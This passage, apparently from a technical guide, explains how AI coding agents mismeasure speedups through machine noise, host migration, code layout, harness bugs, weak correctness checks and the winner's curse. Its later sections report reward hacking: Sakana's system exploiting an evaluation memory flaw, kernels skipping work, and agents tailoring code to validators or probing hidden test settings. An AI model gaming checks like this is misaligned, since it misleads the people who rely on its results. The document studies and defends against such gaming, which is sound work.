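An agent can create much of this noise itself. Developers often run several agents on one machine, and one agent may start several experiments at once. If one experiment compiles a large project, which can occupy every core, while another runs its benchmark, the benchmark competes for cores, cache and memory bandwidth, and the processor may lower its clock speed. Tests that an agent has started in the background and forgotten have the same effect. SkyPilot's agent avoided most of this by running only one experiment at a time on each machine.

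Noise from other agents can also be systematic rather than random. A team of agents might time the baseline at the start of a session, when the machine is quiet, and the edited versions later, when every agent is compiling and testing. Nearly all the edited versions would then look slower than they are.

*KREX* (2026) shows how sharing can change an agent's decision. In one session, an agent had written several versions of a GPU routine whose speeds differed by a few per cent. When 64 agents shared the GPUs without protection, six of the ten pairwise comparisons between these versions ranked the slower one as faster. The version that was actually fastest measured 53.9 microseconds and another measured 49.3, so the agent would have kept the slower one. A second set of timings without the other agents reproduced the original order. The experiment used GPUs, but agents that share a processor's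 cache and memory connection face the same problem.

Interference can be even more severe during training. Chambon and colleagues initially timed model-written programs on the same machines that ran the model and coordinated its training. They ranked each program's speed against human solutions to the same problem, then timed the unchanged program again. Across 23 problems and 425 repetitions, the gap between a program's best and worst rank averaged 41 percentage points. This gap overstates the typical error because it uses the two most extreme results for each problem, but the standard deviation was still 11 points.

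The researchers then added artificial load to test its effect on the timing jobs. Of 724 jobs, 294 failed to finish even without it. With extra load equal to half the machine's processor capacity, 485 failed, and with load equal to twice its capacity, 613 failed. Some jobs ran out of memory and others became extremely slow. An agent that sees only a crash or a timeout may conclude that its edit broke the program and discard a change that works.

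Giving each agent its own machine prevents interference between agents, but the hardware sits idle while the model reasons or edits files. *KREX* instead gives an agent exclusive use of a GPU only for work that needs accurate timing.

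## Shifts that repetition does not remove: new machines, processor models and code layout

Exclusive use of a quiet machine removes much of the random noise, but only helps if the agent stays on that machine. Suppose an agent times the unmodified program on machine A, and the cloud provider then moves the agent's sandbox (its isolated working environment) to machine B, which is 10% faster. The agent makes an edit that does nothing, times the program again and gets a faster result.

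| | Old code, machine A | Edited code, machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Timings (seconds) | 10.02, 9.97, 10.05, 9.98, 9.98 | 9.10, 9.07, 9.12, 9.08, 9.08 |
| Mean | 10.00 | 9.09 |
| Standard deviation | 0.034 | 0.020 |

The agent records a 1.10× speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.095 to 1.105. Both standard deviations are far below SkyPilot's 2% limit. A hundred runs of each version would narrow the interval to about 1.099 to 1.101, so the agent would become more certain of a speedup that doesn't exist.

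The reason is that the measured speedup has two factors:

measured speedup = true speedup × (speed of new machine / speed of old machine)

The second factor is the same in every run, so averaging does not remove it. It can also reverse the apparent direction of a change. An edit that makes the program 4% slower (0.96×) would measure 1.06× on machine B, and the agent would keep it. If machine B were 10% slower than A instead, a real 1.08× speedup would measure 0.97×, and the agent would discard it.

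If the agent keeps comparing with the old timing from machine A, every later edit is credited with a 10% improvement it didn't produce. If the agent instead adopts its latest result as the baseline, later comparisons are fair, but the total speedup it reports still includes the false 10%.

### When the machine changes

Some moves involve a restart, as with the Amazon instances described earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*, if a virtual machine's hardware fails completely, the virtual machine terminates and restarts automatically. Google Cloud warns that its bare-metal instances, which run without a hypervisor, might restart on a different host after maintenance, although a few machine types restart in place. During maintenance, Yandex Cloud restarts machines with GPUs on a new server. It stops preemptible machines, which are cheap but may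 be reclaimed by the provider, so an agent using one may have to continue on different hardware.

Live migration is harder to notice because the virtual machine never restarts. Google Cloud, which uses it for most planned maintenance, first copies the machine's memory to a new host while programs keep running. It then pauses the machine, typically for much less than a second, transfers what remains, and resumes it on the new host. The operating system keeps its settings, files and network address.

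During the pause, the system clock can appear to jump forward by up to five seconds. A benchmark timed with that clock could record a ten-second run as fifteen seconds. The agent would see one slow run, then a lasting change in speed because the new host has different neighbours.

Continuous-integration services, which automatically build and test each change to a project, are another common source of shifts because they often start a fresh virtual machine for every job. CodSpeed's *Benchmark Variance* warns that the old and new versions can therefore run on different processor models. The system libraries can also differ if the provider updated the machine image between the two jobs.

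An agent can also cause a shift by switching machines. SkyPilot's rule of replacing noisy machines reduces random noise, but all timings from the old machine then become misleading as a baseline, so the final comparison on one machine is essential.

### What an agent can record

An agent can store a description of the environment with every result. On Linux, `lscpu` lists the processor model, cache sizes and supported instructions. The agent can also record the boot identifier and the versions of the kernel, compiler and libraries. Linux generates a random boot identifier each time it starts, so if the baseline and edited runs have different identifiers, the host restarted between them or they ran on different hosts.

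Live migration doesn't change the boot identifier, so an agent needs information from the provider to detect a migration. Google Cloud notifies the virtual machine beforehand and logs the migration afterwards. An agent that checks the log can discard the affected run and time the baseline again.

Two servers with matching records can still run at different speeds because, even with the same processor, they can differ in temperature and in the other jobs running on them. The agent can detect a change in the environment more directly by checking whether the running time of a small fixed program, which it never edits, has changed. But it can't safely use that program's slowdown to correct other timings, because two machines rarely differ by the same percentage on all programs. If the agent times the baseline again on the current machine, it doesn't need a correction.

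### One program, different instructions

A container fixes which files a program uses, but some of those files contain several versions of the same routine, and the program selects one when it starts. CodSpeed's *Why glibc is faster on some Github Actions Runners* describes one such case, in which a customer added a single benchmark and eight unrelated benchmarks appeared to slow down.

CodSpeed's tool runs a program on a simulated processor and counts its instructions and cache misses, so other workloads on the same machine can't disturb the count. A hundred runs of ten benchmarks on one machine produced identical results. When CodSpeed repeated the test in ten separate GitHub jobs, four of the ten benchmarks varied. In the one that varied most, nine jobs executed 20,901 instructions and the tenth executed 20,577, about 1.6% fewer. Checksums showed that all ten jobs had built the same program.

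The tenth job had run on an Intel Xeon processor and the other nine on an AMD EPYC. GitHub lets customers choose the operating system and the type of machine, but not the processor model. Most of the difference was in `malloc`, the memory allocation function in glibc, which is the standard C library on most Linux systems. Both machines had the same version of glibc.

glibc adapts to the processor in several ways. It reads the cache sizes to decide when a large copy should bypass the cache, and it uses specialised instructions where the processor supports them. Since version 2.33, the system can also choose between complete builds of a library for different generations of processor. CodSpeed describes these mechanisms but doesn't establish which of them changed `malloc`.

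The effect in this case was small, and CodSpeed expects it to be negligible for benchmarks that run for more than a millisecond, unless they allocate or copy a lot of memory. The effect could be larger with other libraries. OpenBLAS, which many scientific programs use for matrix arithmetic, also selects its main routines by processor model, and those routines can take up most of a program's running time.

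A change of processor can therefore alter how much an edit helps, as well as how fast the machine runs. An agent that replaces a library's copying routine with its own loop might speed up the code on a processor for which the library has no fast version of the routine, and slow it down on one for which it does. Chen and colleagues replayed human-written optimisations on four machine types to test how this affects benchmark scores.

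The `GLIBC_TUNABLES` setting can turn off processor features one at a time, but CodSpeed considers this too awkward to maintain. Using GitHub's larger machines may also help, since those with eight virtual CPUs had the same processor in all 100 of CodSpeed's test runs. The company chose to log the environment and warn customers when it changes. The processor difference explained only part of the customer's original complaint, and CodSpeed attributes the rest to a cause related to memory fragmentation.

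### Where code and data sit in memory

A program's speed also depends on the addresses of its code and data, and almost any edit can change them. Processors load memory into their caches in small blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. A short loop that fits in one line can run faster than the same loop spread across two. If an agent adds a function near the start of a file, the functions after it may move, which can speed up or slow down a frequently used loop elsewhere.

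The classic demonstration is *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009), which tested whether a compiler's stronger optimisation setting, O3, produced faster programs than the ordinary setting, O2. It used 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, and varied two details that should not affect the result.

One detail was link order, the order in which the build tool joins the compiled files into a program. Across 33 link orders for perlbench, a version of the Perl interpreter, O3's apparent effect ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. For five of the 12 programs, link order determined whether O3 appeared to help or hurt performance.

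The other detail was the total size of the environment variables, the text settings that Unix passes to every program. Making an unused variable longer changed the apparent effect of O3 on the fluid simulation lbm from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. Unix places these settings in memory before the program's stack, which holds its local variables, so a longer setting moves the stack. When Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at a fixed address, the effect disappeared in every program except perlbench, which copies the environment variables into another part of its memory.

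Each version ran five times per configuration, and the confidence intervals were narrow. A researcher who used only one configuration would have had a precise, repeatable answer that might have been wrong. Averaging over the whole suite of programs didn't solve the problem, because the average speedup still varied by 7% across 66 configurations.

These are the extremes. On the newer of the two processors, the median program's result varied by only 2% with link order and 1% with environment size, compared with 8% and 4% on the older one. Mytkowicz and colleagues also turned off a Linux security feature that moves the stack to a random address each time a program starts. With it on, as it normally is, the stack effect should mostly become random noise that averaging can reduce. Link order remains a problem because Linux moves a program's code only by whole pages, normally 4,096 bytes, so a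 loop keeps the same position within the cache line on every run.

CodSpeed lists code position among the reasons that benchmark results change when the code being tested does not. If a function jumps to a distant instruction not in the nearest cache, fetching it can take 10 to 40 processor cycles, or more than 100 if it has to come from main memory. Compilers also use size thresholds to decide whether to copy a small function into the code that calls it, so a minor edit can cross a threshold and change the surrounding machine code. According to CodSpeed, these effects typically last less than a microsecond and are often invisible in wall-clock time. They matter more inside a loop that runs millions of times.

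Other causes on the same list can produce either random noise or a systematic shift, depending on when they change. Standard hash tables in Rust and Go arrange their contents differently each time a program starts, which adds random noise. Linux can list the files in a directory in a constant order on one machine but in a different order on another machine with a different filesystem. For a program that processes a whole directory, this causes a systematic shift only when the machine changes.

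Timing the baseline again on the same machine doesn't expose a layout effect, because the edited program does run faster there. The gain is misleading because it comes from a favourable code layout that the next edit may undo. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend varying the layout deliberately. They measured perlbench in 484 configurations, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, and ran it three times in each. The average speedup from O3 was 1.007×, with a margin of 0.003. At about five seconds per run, measuring both optimisation settings takes roughly four hours. An agent could run a smaller version of the test, rebuilding the old and new code in a few different link orders before it accepts a gain of a few per cent.

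### Meta's study: new programs against stored timings

Chambon and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, faced the same problem on a larger scale. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many programs and becomes more likely to write the kind that earns high rewards. They wanted to reward speed as well as correctness. Their best method ranks each new program against human solutions to the same problem. The human solutions were timed in earlier runs, so every ranking compared new timings with old ones.

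The researchers' original setup timed programs on the training machines. This setup produced the average swing of 41 percentage points in an unchanged program's rank described earlier, even though those reruns took place outside training. For one problem, the swing reached 74 points. On 18 of 22 problems, the tests that had taken longer in the stored data tended to be among the slower ones in some reruns and among the faster ones in others.

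Chambon and colleagues used 36,660 pairs of timings to test four simple kinds of formula for converting timings between the training machines and a separate timing service. On problems left out of the fitting, all four were less accurate than using the average duration as the prediction.

They therefore used the separate service, which reserves processor cores for each job and gives each test 1 GB of memory and at most ten seconds. Repeated measurements there were much steadier, but they drifted over longer periods as the service's load changed and as engineers upgraded its software or moved it to other infrastructure. The stored human timings gradually stopped matching new measurements.

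#### How the correction works

Drift of this kind affects most programs in a similar way, so a straight line can describe it:

current time ≈ *a* × stored time + *b*

Here *a* represents a proportional change, such as a faster processor, and *b* is a fixed delay, the 53-millisecond offset mentioned earlier. To estimate them, Chambon and colleagues reran 33 problems with 10,841 human solutions about 20 times each.

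Suppose four human solutions have stored times of 0.100, 0.120, 0.150 and 0.200 seconds, and the service has since added a delay of 0.053 seconds. A new program that would once have taken 0.110 seconds now takes 0.163, which is slower than three of the four stored times. The correction adds the same delay to the human times, raising them to 0.153, 0.173, 0.203 and 0.253 seconds, and the new program is then slower than only one.

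Chambon and colleagues report that the correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh measurements from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Converting times with a single rising line doesn't change their order, so the improvement is probably in rankings that mix old and new times, as in the example.

The correction can become outdated during training. Two training runs with the same settings behaved very differently, and the one with almost no visible service failures had rewards that varied more than twice as much. The researchers suspect that the service was returning slower or noisier timings without reporting errors, but ordinary randomness in training could also explain the difference. They considered timing a fixed set of programs throughout training to detect such changes, but too few programs would give a noisy estimate and too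 many would slow the service. Instead, they timed programs for the same problem close together and discarded results more than 30 training steps old.

#### A simulation of noisy ranking

In an appendix, Chambon and colleagues simulated how often the faster of two programs can be identified from noisy timings. One program was about 20% slower on average, but the gap varied from test to test, so even with perfect timing, the program that was faster on average would be slower on about one test in six.

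They compared two rules for choosing the winner. A time limit accepts a program only if its slowest test finishes in time. A win count compares the programs test by test and chooses the one that is faster more often. They applied both rules to problems with 35 tests of about a tenth of a second each and to problems with 122 tests of a few seconds each.

On the short tests, random delays of about 100 milliseconds cut the time limit's accuracy to about 55%, close to guessing, even though the researchers chose the best possible limit afterwards. The win count stayed clearly better than chance because errors on individual tests partly cancelled out. Both rules worked much better on the long tests. The simulation supports lengthening the tests before adjusting the scoring rule.

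A win count helps guard against random noise but not against a systematic shift. If two identical programs ran on different machines and one machine was 10% faster, the program on that machine would win nearly every test, and adding tests would only make the result look more convincing.

#### What training achieved

Chambon and colleagues built a dataset with larger inputs and kept only the 1,302 problems whose tests varied enough in duration. They trained models on 1,000 of these problems and tested the models on the other 302. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Each figure is the percentage of single attempts that met the condition.

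| Reward used in training | Correct | Correct and in fastest half of human solutions | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness and raw running time, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Correctness only, improved tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Correctness and raw running time, improved tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Correctness and rank against corrected human times, improved tests | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

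Rewarding raw running time raised the share of programs in the fastest half by only 0.9 points on the original tests and 1.1 on the improved tests. Gaps below about 2 points could be chance, because results vary between repeated training runs. The ranked reward raised the share by 10.7 points over correctness-only training on the same tests. On CWM 32B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30.7% with correctness-only training on the original tests and 50.4% with the ranked reward, and the share of correct programs hardly changed.

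The ranked reward depends on tests that separate fast programs from slow ones, because a ranking of nearly equal timings mostly rewards noise. When the researchers trained for 5,000 steps on problems whose tests all took similar times, the share of programs in the fastest 30% was 9.1%, compared with 16.1% with the selected problems.

The table doesn't isolate the value of the timing correction, because the runs that rewarded raw time also used the separate service. The ranked reward also differs from the raw-time reward in more than its calibration. The researchers tried to train with timings from the training machines, but seven of the eight attempts ran out of memory and stopped after 160 to 1,620 of the planned 5,000 steps. The eighth finished, but it rewarded only correctness and ran none of the long tests. It therefore remains unknown what a model would learn from such timings.

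Chambon and colleagues also tested how much their scores depend on the correction by shifting the timings after training. The order of the training methods mostly stayed the same, but the size of the advantage changed. For CWM 32B, the ranked reward put 64% more programs in the fastest half than standard training did. Shifting the timings to make all model-written programs look much faster against the human solutions reduced that advantage to about 15%. Simulating a slow service instead increased it to between 100% and 200%, depending on how strict the speed requirement was.

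## Bugs in the benchmark harness

Random noise and changes of machine distort timings, but a bug in the harness can make the script time the wrong program, give it the wrong data or stop the clock too early. In *How to benchmark*, Scherer (2026) considers such mistakes a bigger danger than noise and advises researchers to assume that an untested benchmark is wrong.

### Timing the wrong program

A stale build is an old executable that the script times in place of the new one. For example, if compilation fails and the script continues, it runs the executable from the previous build. The agent then measures a speedup of 1.00× and discards an edit it never tested.

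Scherer finds it surprisingly common for a script to compare a program with itself. People then tend to conclude from the matching results that the difference between the versions doesn't matter in practice. An agent can easily check for this mistake by adding a one-second pause to the new version. If the measured time doesn't rise by a second, the script is timing something else. Liu and colleagues guard against stale builds by rebuilding the program for every test.

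The script can also run the new build without reaching the edited code, as happened when SkyPilot's benchmark left flash attention off. Putting the pause inside the edited function exposes this too.

Wrong build or run settings are harder to spot because the program works normally. A compiler's debug mode, which makes errors easier to trace, can produce a program several times slower than its release mode. Liu and colleagues changed only the build and run settings of one agent's version of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, and its speed ranged from 0.29× to 2.12× the baseline's. If a script builds the old and new versions with different settings, the settings' effect on speed looks like the effect of the agent's edit. Printing and comparing the build and run commands for both versions takes seconds.

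A single setting can change a benchmark's conclusion. KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 tasks in which language models write GPU routines, called kernels, to replace those of the machine-learning library PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard baseline had turned off a PyTorch option that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA GPUs while slightly reducing precision. The paper estimates that turning it on makes PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. On tasks that chain several operations, the average speedup of kernels by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.67× to 0.88×. A full-precision baseline is defensible, but the models' kernels were allowed to use faster hardware that the baseline could not.

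### Giving it the wrong work

A benchmark's input can be too small for a code edit to noticeably change the measured time. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds. At that scale, the fixed overhead of starting a GPU kernel can take up most of the measured time.

The task for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, originally took 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 milliseconds of that was start-up time, an edit that doubled the speed of the remaining work would give a measured speedup of only 1.13×. The developers enlarged the input until the task took 6.97 milliseconds, where the same edit would give a measured speedup of 2.00×.

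An agent can check for this by doubling the input and seeing whether the running time grows as expected. Scherer recommends giving every benchmark an adjustable size for this kind of test. *KernelShift* (2026), another kernel benchmark, instead repeats each routine until a sample lasts at least 10 milliseconds. Repetition makes the sample long enough for the clock to measure, but a small input may stay in the processor's cache throughout and so fail to test an edit that improves access to main memory.

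A benchmark can also go wrong by checking results left over from an earlier run. If a program crashes before writing its output, the script may check yesterday's output file instead. The test then passes, and the crash looks like a very fast run. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a subtler case, a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04×. The speedup came from returning the same block of memory on every call, which meant that a second call would overwrite the first result.

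Deleting old outputs before each run prevents the file error. Changing the input between repetitions exposes programs that reuse old answers. When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately kept the input the same, one submission that stored earlier results showed a 5,309× speedup, compared with 20× on new inputs.

### Recording the wrong time

Many programs start a task and continue without waiting for it to finish. A program typically takes only a few microseconds to hand a task to a GPU. If the timer stops then, a five-millisecond calculation can appear to take 0.01 milliseconds. Background disk writes can cause the same error on a CPU. The remedy is to wait for all outstanding work to finish before reading the clock, as Budanaz and colleagues' judge does. An agent can check its timer by running the task a thousand times and timing the whole process from outside. If the script reports 0.01 milliseconds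 per task but the process takes five seconds, the timer is leaving out most of the work.

The script can also misread a correct measurement, as it did in SkyPilot's experiment. If it reads milliseconds as microseconds, the result is wrong by a factor of a thousand. If it treats tokens per second as a duration, the agent keeps every change that makes the program slower. SkyPilot's rule of checking the script's results against the benchmark's own output catches most such errors.

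Two programs may also interpret the same setting differently. Scherer compared three schedulers, which divide work among threads, and found that one performed with *N* threads about as well as the others did with *N* − 1. The libraries counted threads differently, and the documentation didn't make this clear. The researchers first tried to explain the gap in their analysis, then corrected the number they passed to that scheduler.

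### Correctness checks that accept wrong output

A program that skips part of its work is usually faster, so a weak correctness check also makes the measured speedup unreliable. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested KernelBench's check by inserting thousands of small faults into correct kernels. For 7,384 of the faulty versions, they found at least one valid input that produced a wrong result. The official check missed 16.9% of these. It missed 8.7% of simple arithmetic faults but 78.6% of numerical precision faults.

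Part of the cause is the tolerance, the size of error that the check permits. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to 393,216 numbers. The average share is about 0.0000025, but the check permits an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

Another cause is that the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a ReLU that returns its input unchanged gives the right answer. Testing with additional random inputs from the same range would never reveal the fault.

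An agent can test a checker by giving it programs that are wrong on purpose, such as one that returns zeros. Liu and colleagues did this for two of their tasks, and the checks rejected all eight invalid programs and passed every valid variant. Testing valid programs matters because a check that is too strict can reject a correct program that adds numbers in a different order and so rounds them differently. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that tests kernels with more extreme inputs, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times, which would lead an agent to discard edits that work.

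Estimates of how many bad kernels pass depend on what counts as correct. The verifier in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's original check had accepted, and accepted only 14 that the original check had rejected. But the stricter verifier also tests properties such as memory reuse, so some of the 1,487 may compute the right numbers in ordinary use. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that KernelBench overstates the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

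### Why an agent may not notice

An agent that writes its own benchmark script is badly placed to review it. If it has misunderstood which field holds the speed, it will make the same mistake when it rereads the script. It also usually sees only a summary number and never opens the log that contains evidence of a bug, such as a warning or an unexpectedly small record count.

Agents may also lack a sense of which values are plausible. Scherer's rule of thumb is that "2x is good news, 10x is the sign of a bug". A rough calculation is a better guide. If each operation should take 20 to 50 processor cycles, so that the whole benchmark takes one to three seconds, a result of 0.2 or 7 seconds needs an explanation. Scherer writes down the expected result before each benchmark, because a surprising number is easy to explain away afterwards, and an agent could do the same in one line of its log.

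How well the 10× rule works depends on how inefficient the original code is. On Cui and colleagues' deliberately slow programs, several agents averaged speedups of more than 7× after checks. Edits can also multiply each other's effects. In one program that Liu and colleagues examined, a change gave a speedup of 1.01× on its own and 6.4× once another change was in place. An agent that rejected every large speedup would therefore discard some of its best optimisations.

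Plausible numbers don't prove that the harness works either. In the overnight run described by O'Reilly, a linter kept changing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The agent ran 40 experiments. It kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. The article's author began reading the logs only because experiments 30 to 38 had brought no improvement.

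Forty experiments of five minutes each add up to only 3 hours and 20 minutes of training, so the author's estimate of four lost hours must include other time. The linter may not have caused the whole plateau, since the agent could have run out of easy improvements. The author's remedy is a three-line file integrity check before every experiment. The script could, for example, record a checksum when the agent saves the file and stop the experiment if the checksum has changed.

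### What the hardware allows

Some wrong results are physically impossible, and an agent can identify them without knowing where the bug is. A program can't finish before the machine has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic:

minimum time = max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak operations per second)

Suppose a program adds up one billion numbers of 8 bytes each, on a machine whose memory delivers 40 gigabytes per second. It has to read 8 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.2 seconds. If the script reports 0.02 seconds, the memory would have had to deliver 400 gigabytes per second, so either the program read less data than intended or the timing is wrong.

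The same calculation limits the possible speedup. If the original program takes 0.3 seconds, no edit that still reads all the data from memory can make it more than 1.5× faster. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel with a measured speedup of 374× on KernelBench. PyTorch's own ReLU does little more than read each number and write the result, so a speedup that large strongly suggests that the new kernel skipped the work, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed.

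The speed of arithmetic limits how fast some programs can run. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 2-byte numbers on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 megabytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The multiplication also needs about 137 billion operations, which take 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion per second, so it cannot finish in less time than that. Real programs rarely reach the peak, so even a result close to the limit is worth checking.

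Budanaz and colleagues combine hardware limits with other automatic checks, which flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions for manual inspection. Hardware limits only catch results that are too fast, so they wouldn't have caught SkyPilot's parsing bug, which made the program look too slow. The memory limit also doesn't apply if the data fit in the processor's cache, or if an edit legitimately reduces the amount of data read.

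### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The system used several language models to write kernels, tested and timed them, and showed the models earlier successes to improve on. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels that ran at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× among those 186 and speedups of at least 50× for a few operations. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, according to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

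Before the announcement, Sakana had already discarded some false results in which its system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Outsiders soon found more. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, found a subtle error in the code and argued that the wildly different results of two benchmark runs should have made Sakana suspicious.

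Sakana apologised within days. In the statement that Halfacree quotes, the company said its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the tasks themselves. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

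That range equals 1.1× to 2×, and the original median of 1.52× lies inside it. A few absurd values can dominate a headline or an average but barely move a median. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that an updated system averaged 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49× after the researchers removed the tasks with known flaws. About three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared, although removing whole tasks may also have removed some real gains.

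Some of the large speedups may have been real. Sakana reported a speedup of about 57× for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This multiplication only needs to scale each row, so a baseline that performs a full matrix multiplication does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary. A 57× speedup over that baseline is possible, but it would be due more to the baseline's inefficiency than to the quality of the new kernel.

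Later benchmarks closed many of these gaps. The revised paper introduced robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states and estimates its running time in more than one way. KernelBench v0.1 enlarged the small tasks, repaired others whose outputs hardly varied, and added the check against hardware limits. Zhang and colleagues used PyTorch's faster setting as the baseline and tested each kernel on inputs they had enlarged, shrunk or made negative. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup across KernelBench fell from 1.43× to 0.88×.

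Du and colleagues found that this stricter check detected 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official one, with 4.0 points coming from the new inputs and 4.5 from a tighter tolerance. But it never changes the dimensions of the input, so it can't catch a kernel that fails only on arrays of an awkward length. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions fixed on purpose, because they consider it legitimate to tune a kernel for a known size. Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of faults with just two inputs per task, which they chose to expose as many different faults as possible. They detected 94.8% of the faults that they hadn't used to choose the inputs.

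### Mistake, shortcut or exploitation

Ha said that Sakana's system had "cheated", while Beyer described a bug. Both descriptions can be true, because the evaluation code was flawed and a search that keeps high-scoring kernels will keep one that benefits from the flaw, even if no model identified it.

An honest bug, such as a stale build, produces a wrong measurement of code that does its job. An agent takes a shortcut by accident when its edit skips required work or relies on a quirk of the test data, but the tests pass and the agent believes it has found a real optimisation. An agent exploits the benchmark when it submits an edit that it knows will raise the score without improving the program's intended work.

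Running the unmodified program and testing the edited one on new inputs can help to distinguish a harness bug from a shortcut. If the unmodified program also gets a wrong result, the harness has a bug. If only the edited program looks fast, and its speedup or correctness disappears on new inputs, the edit is a shortcut. Neither test shows what the agent knew, so someone has to read its session log to find out.

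Even that record can be ambiguous. In one of Budanaz and colleagues' tasks, the agents could read a program that generated test data. The program always placed the item to be found in the same region, although the task didn't require this. Twelve final answers searched that region first and failed when the judge placed a matching item earlier. The agents may have honestly mistaken the pattern for part of the task. In another session, an agent submitted programs designed to discover hidden test settings, which is hard to explain as a mistake. The agent gained nothing, because the final test used different settings.

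*PERFOPT-Bench* illustrates how much an audit can change. Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent scaffold on 12 C programs with a median length of about 15,000 lines. They built the tasks by adding inefficiencies to open-source code and used a trial agent to adjust the difficulty. The agents could see a benchmark program and a test script, but not the final evaluator or its inputs.

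A few first-round results were far higher than the rest, with recorded speedups of 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×. In a representative case, the session record showed that the agent had studied how the validator used the program and tailored the code to that use. The researchers discarded the affected results and repeated the evaluations with instructions that forbade such shortcuts. The speedups they kept from these cases ranged from about 1.0× to 13.1×. Because these figures come from new evaluations, comparing 492.8× with 13.1× doesn't show how much of the original program's speedup was real.

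The audit was also limited because a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and each combination attempted each task only once, on one computer. The manual review concentrated on extreme results, so it could easily have missed a shortcut worth 1.5×. Cui and colleagues saw shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, but they don't treat this as a measured rate.

They also acknowledge that the boundary depends on the task. Developers often tune a program for the data it will process, and an agent that does so for a company's real workload may be doing good engineering. In a benchmark meant to test general improvements, the same tuning can be a shortcut. The revised instructions therefore tell agents that the final evaluation may use a different benchmark program.

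## How an agent's search turns noise into false progress

Even when the benchmark script is correct and the noise is purely random, an agent's results become more misleading as it tries more edits. The agent keeps the edits with the best timings, which tend to be the luckiest ones, so it overestimates their speedups. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### The best of many worthless edits

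Suppose an agent tries 30 edits that don't change the program's speed. It times each one once, with 2% noise, and compares it with a baseline time that it knows exactly. The timings are correct on average, but the best of the 30 appears about 4% faster. The general formula is

expected false gain of the best edit = κ × σ / √*n*

where σ is the noise of a single run, *n* is the number of runs averaged for each edit, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are edits. For 30 edits κ is about 2.04.

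| Worthless edits tried | κ | False gain, one run each | False gain, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% | 3.2% |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of edits *K*, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *K*) when *K* is very large. Under SkyPilot's 2% rule, with five runs per experiment, the best of 30 worthless edits would appear about 1.8% faster, close to the 2.1% that exp-08 seemed to gain.

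A program's minimum running time limits how fast a worthless edit can appear by luck. But if the agent happens to time the baseline during a slow spell, every later edit looks faster. If the agent times the baseline only once, the chance that at least one of 30 worthless edits beats it is 30 in 31.

When some edits do have an effect, the best timing reflects both a real speedup and favourable noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the real share of the winner's advantage over the average edit. It is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the edits' true effects and *e* is that of the noise. If the true effects average zero, *s* is 1% and *e* is 2%, the real share is one fifth. The best of 30 edits then appears 4.6% faster but is really only 0.9% faster. The truly fastest edit would have gained 2.0%, so the agent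 has missed more than half of the available improvement. Averaging 16 runs per edit would lower the apparent gain to 2.3% and raise the real one to 1.8%.

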